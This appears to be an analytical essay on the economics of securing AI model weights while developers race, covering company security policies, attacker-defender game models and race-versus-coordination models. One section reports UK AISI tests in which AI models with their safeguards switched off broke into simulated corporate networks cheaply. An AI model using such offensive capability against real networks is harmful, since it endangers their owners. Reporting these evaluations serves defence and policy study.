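| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
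| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise closely resembles what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take as much precaution as its lead allows. The second is to follow careful rivals. No promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. The lead has recently changed hands every few weeks, so the first promise may never apply.

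The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, according to a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch. The blog found similar clauses at two competitors after May 2025. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, but only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind described its security levels as recommendations and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It recommended about level 4 security only for AI that does almost all AI research by itself.

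### Is competition the reason?

These clauses are the best evidence that the race models describe something real. If developers lacked strong security only because it was technically difficult, their promises would not need to mention rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggests even more directly that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity. It also says that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two players each do better by letting the other down. But B in the two-developer example also gains from A's restraint, getting 60 points instead of 50. The objection seems to be that rivals would probably never return the restraint.

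Companies also have a reason to blame competition, since it sounds better than reluctance to spend money or annoy researchers. It therefore helps to look at which measures they adopt. The race models predict that developers will take the precautions that barely slow them down and avoid the rest. Anthropic limited outgoing data, a restriction most researchers can work with, but did not aim to stop insiders whom it could stop only by interfering with their work. That choice fits the models, but it also has a simpler explanation, because a trusted engineer with access to the weights is among the hardest thieves to stop.

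Technical difficulty clearly matters at the highest security level. RAND found in 2024 that parts of level 5 still had to be invented, including special hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights. A monopolist couldn't have bought these parts either, but it could have waited for them, and the rewrite's author describes a pause as one of the few ways to be ready in time. The race therefore compounds the difficulty, because a company with close rivals risks falling behind if it waits for engineers to solve the problem.

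Anthropic began two "moonshot" security projects in April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). Such projects are meant to find unconventional protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. They can run alongside AI research without slowing it much, so a company in a race can still pursue them.

Doubt about the threat is another possible explanation. The rewrite's author questions whether protecting weights should come first, and worries that doing so left too little effort for the many small improvements that guard against all kinds of attack. Evidence of danger has also been hard to obtain. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Dean expected American companies to put off tighter security in 2025 because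 good models with freely available weights were close behind theirs, which made a theft less damaging. In the theft model, developers neglect security in that case even when it would slow them only modestly.

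## What do the models leave out?

In the theft model, a security level of 0.25 stops a quarter of all thefts, however hard the thief tries. Real attackers decide how hard to try, and they can study a company's defences first. This omission could change the results more than any other, because the value of a security measure depends on how attackers respond to it.

### Attackers who choose

Ebel and Mitra let a company choose its defences first and then let the attacker choose how many times to try. In one of their examples, a theft costs the company 10 and earns the attacker 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. Without extra security, an attempt succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Their formulas give these results:

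| Security spending | Attempts | Chance of theft | Company's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6.88 | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

With some security in place, the attacker makes more attempts, because one or two are no longer enough, but the chance of theft still falls. As security spending rises, further attempts eventually cost the attacker more than they can earn, and at 6.88 the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence, and here it is also the company's cheapest choice. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, which treats the threat as a single attack, the company would spend only 1.74. At that level, the attacker makes nearly twice as many attempts as it would against a company that spent nothing.

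The advice reverses when the attacker has much more to gain. If the prize is worth 1,000 attempts instead of ten, deterring the attacker costs about 749. A company that loses only 10 from a theft then does best to spend nothing, because anything it can afford barely lowers the chance of theft. So if attackers choose their effort, a developer has more reason to protect itself against thieves with modest gains and less reason to try to stop a state that badly wants its model. A racing developer has even less reason to try to stop states, because the effort would slow it down long before providing much protection.

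Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, distinguish between finding flaws before an attacker does and repairing the damage after a break-in. The defender again moves first, which is what "Stackelberg" means. The attacker gives up once

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Here m is how fast the defender finds flaws, and μ is how fast it ends a break-in. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside, r is how productive its search is, and c is how costly that search is. In the main example, the right-hand side is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker gets in half the time. Doubling both deters it.

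Majumdar and Chavan had attacks on running AI systems in mind, but fast repair helps less against the theft of weights. A company can throw an intruder out of its network, but the thief keeps the copy, which loses value only as newer models overtake it. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on finding flaws before attackers do, and in the example m would have to quadruple.

A defender that could deter an attacker may still not want to pay to do so. In the same example, unless repair is very cheap, deterrence is worthwhile only if each unit of m costs no more than 1. If each unit of m costs 1.5 and each unit of μ costs 2, the defender does best to accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

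### When security provokes an attack

In both of these models, extra security may attract more effort from attackers but never makes a break-in more likely. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) describes how extra security could make one more likely. An attacker that adopts AI can mount stronger attacks and also learn to evade a company's AI tools. Evasion is useful only against a company that has such tools, so a company that invests in them gives the attacker a reason to adopt AI.

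The next table uses invented numbers in Bono's formula. In this example, AI raises the attacker's odds against an undefended system by 20 per cent and makes the company's defences a quarter as effective. Adopting AI costs the attacker 18 per cent of the prize's value.

| Investment in defence | Chance of a break-in without AI | Chance with AI | Does the attacker adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 49% | No |
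| 3 | 20% | 41% | Yes |
| 10 | 8% | 26% | No |

A company that raises its security investment from 1 to 3 increases its risk from 33 to 41 per cent, because using AI becomes worth the cost to the attacker. At an investment of 10, the defences are strong enough that using AI is no longer worth the cost.

Bono thinks this kind of provocation no longer happens, because attackers can now adopt AI at almost no fixed cost and so use it whatever the company does. In the example, the "with AI" column then applies throughout, and more defence always lowers the risk. But Bono expects a state with a lot to gain to switch to simpler methods, rather than give up, when a company blocks its elaborate ones. A developer that improves its network security could then face more attempts to bribe its staff.

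Bono's model also supports using warnings from one entry point to help defend the others, which should take researchers little time. If a company must divide a fixed monitoring capacity among many entry points, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to their number. With the 38 routes that RAND lists, it would be 38 times as large as with one. If a warning at one entry point is a tenth as useful at each of the others, the factor falls to about 8, and if it is fully useful everywhere, the number of entry points no longer affects the attacker's advantage.

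Companies could also share such warnings with one another, but each would bear the cost of its own sharing while all of them benefited. Bono therefore expects companies to share too little. He also expects them to spend too much on their own defences, since part of the benefit is that the attacker goes to someone else. That overspending would counteract the shortfall that a race causes, though Bono argues for it informally and does not derive it from the model.

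### Cheaper attacks and cheaper proofs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest network so far, which has no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

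Eight months earlier, AI was not clearly cheaper than a person. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026) estimated that a successful AI attack on an easier AISI network cost between $2,900 and $3,500, while a human expert would have charged between $1,750 and $2,625. The networks and counting methods differ, so these figures can't be used to calculate how quickly the cost of AI attacks fell. Other measures also suggest that AI is improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task AI could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months.

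Cheap attacks are also becoming possible with models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a fixed-length test: about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on one of AISI's simulated attacks.

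In Majumdar and Chavan's formula, if attacks become ten times cheaper, the defender needs ten times as much protection to deter them. In the theft model, cheaper attacks mean that the same security measures stop fewer thefts, so a developer has to accept more delay to reach each level of security. If complete security delays a developer by 20 months instead of 16, two equal developers lower their security from 0.67 to 0.33, and three lower theirs from 0.25 to zero. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A developer in a race may reassess and conclude that a little more security is no longer worth the delay.

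AI has also greatly reduced the work needed for formal verification, a strong form of defence that involves proving mathematically that a program cannot fail in a specified way. This used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

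A proof remains valid however cheap attacks become, whereas finding and fixing flaws one by one can take a long time. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, each round of testing has at least a 10 per cent chance of finding any given one, and every repair lasts. By Majumdar and Chavan's results, the company can be 99 per cent sure that none are left after 116 rounds. But if engineers keep adding code, they can introduce new flaws as fast as they fix old ones, so the system may never be free of flaws even if each one is eventually fixed. AI developers change their code constantly, and a race gives them a reason to change it faster.

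Verification could reduce the delay caused by an isolated network, because AI can do part of the work of rebuilding the engineers' tools. The developer then uses more computing power and less of its researchers' time. If the delay from complete security fell from 16 to 12 months, three developers would raise their security from 0.25 to 0.67. But verification removes only part of the delay, because a proof about software cannot stop an engineer with authorised access from taking a bribe.

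Attackers benefit from cheaper AI sooner than defenders do. Bono points out that a company can use AI to attack itself and find its weaknesses, but it must then fix each one without breaking anything its staff or customers rely on. Attackers don't have this constraint, so the change in costs probably lowers the level of security developers choose until they have rebuilt their systems. After that, it could raise the level they choose.

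### Copying without stealing

A competitor may not need to steal the weights. It can train its own model on a leading model's answers, as US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of doing, or hire the people who built the leading model. In the theft model, a developer with complete security keeps the whole reward, so the model overstates how much of the reward guarding the weights can protect.

Suppose rivals who copy a model's answers take a share of the winner's reward even when the model's weights are safe. If thieves also get the weights, the winner loses half the reward in total, as in the base case. The table shows what equal developers choose.

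| Share lost to copying alone | Two developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

Security falls because the winner now loses less to a theft. If copying takes 10 per cent, a theft takes only 40 of the winner's remaining 90 points. A fixed loss from theft, such as a fine, softens the effect. If the victim also loses 5 points in each theft, security with three developers falls from 0.63 to 0.47 instead of to zero.

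Outsiders still need developers to protect the weights, because a hostile state that stole them would usually get a stronger model than it could by training one on the original model's answers.

A developer can limit copying without slowing its researchers, for example by watching for customers who request answers on a huge scale. The main cost is lost sales. If this stops the copying, guarding the weights becomes worthwhile again, so the two kinds of protection reinforce each other. Keeping knowledge from leaving with staff is harder. A rich company can pay people to stay, which doesn't slow its research, and it may be more willing to do this than to restrict what they can see.

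### Rewards from outside

The theft model includes developers and thieves but leaves out customers, insurers, courts and governments, all of which could make security more profitable. Customers can't see how well a company guards its weights, so they would have to rely on an inspector's certificate.

Courts could raise the fixed loss, D, by making a careless developer pay for the harm to others. But even after a theft is discovered, someone has to show that the harm came from the stolen copy and not from another model. Insurance could give companies a reason to improve security before a theft if careless ones pay higher premiums, but it could remove the reason they already had if everyone pays the same premium and every loss is covered. Insurers also have no commercial reason to charge for thefts that nobody will discover, or for harm to outsiders that no court will make the developer pay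 for.

A government can avoid the problem of undiscovered thefts by paying for security directly. It could offer each developer a contract that the developer would keep only if inspectors confirmed complete security, regardless of who won the race. In the base case with three developers and a reward of 100 points, a developer gains at most about 2.5 points by cutting its security when the other two have complete security, so a contract worth slightly more would stop it. The contract would have to be worth about 4 points to persuade the first developer to raise its security from 0.25 to complete while the others left theirs unchanged.

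These amounts are small because the contract has to cover only the difference between two choices, and a developer that slows down also protects its winnings. The real figure depends on how much security slows development, and inspectors would need to be able to tell complete security from a good imitation. The White House Accord already provides for safety audits, so inspecting security too would not require a wholly new institution.

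Governments can also share the cost, but a rich developer would gain more from help that saves time than from money. A government that vetted new staff in two weeks instead of a year, or supplied tested hardware, would shorten the delay. In the theft model, cutting that delay from 16 months to 12 has as much effect for three developers as adding a fixed loss of between 5 and 6 points to every theft.

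### Is it a race at all?

All these results assume that developers gain by being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when this leads two countries to hurry. Each country chooses a careful pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country hurries, the careful one has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either hurries, both lose c because of the danger this creates.

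Hurrying alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to hurry whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20, so both countries would hurry even at a cost of 10.

If c is 30, a country that expects the other to be careful now prefers to be careful too, and an agreement could hold without punishments. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts instead of chasing rabbits.

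The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that people who fear losing control of AI should see the situation this way. In its model, a side that builds a very powerful AI alone either wins or causes a catastrophe, and if nobody builds one, nothing changes. If the catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive once its probability exceeds

1/(1 + k).

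The threshold is 50 per cent when k = 1 and 10 per cent when k = 9. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. On those figures, they should prefer a joint pause to building alone if they think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will greatly extend human life, including their own, could value winning much more highly.

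The RAND paper and the essay disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small compared with the prize, and a coordination game when the danger is large. They differ on how large the danger is, which game theory can't settle.

Even when the danger is large, belief in a race can be enough to produce one. Abraham and colleagues point out that in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too. It faces the danger either way, so it may as well improve its chance of being first. The same is true in the essay's model, which is why the essay describes verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement. With a c of 30 and the other values above, each country has to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will be careful before it will be careful itself. Developers do seem to believe in the race. Abraham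 and colleagues cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win it.

A developer can gain from protecting itself without trusting its rivals, but it may still choose too little security if it is mistaken about the race. Suppose three developers think that complete security would cut their odds against each rival by 70 per cent, as in the base case, when it would cut them by only 45 per cent. All three choose a security level of 0.25, although complete security would be best for each. A developer that discovers the mistake can raise its expected reward from 20.8 points to 24.2 by moving to complete security, even if the other two still believe the delay would be too great and stay at 0.25.
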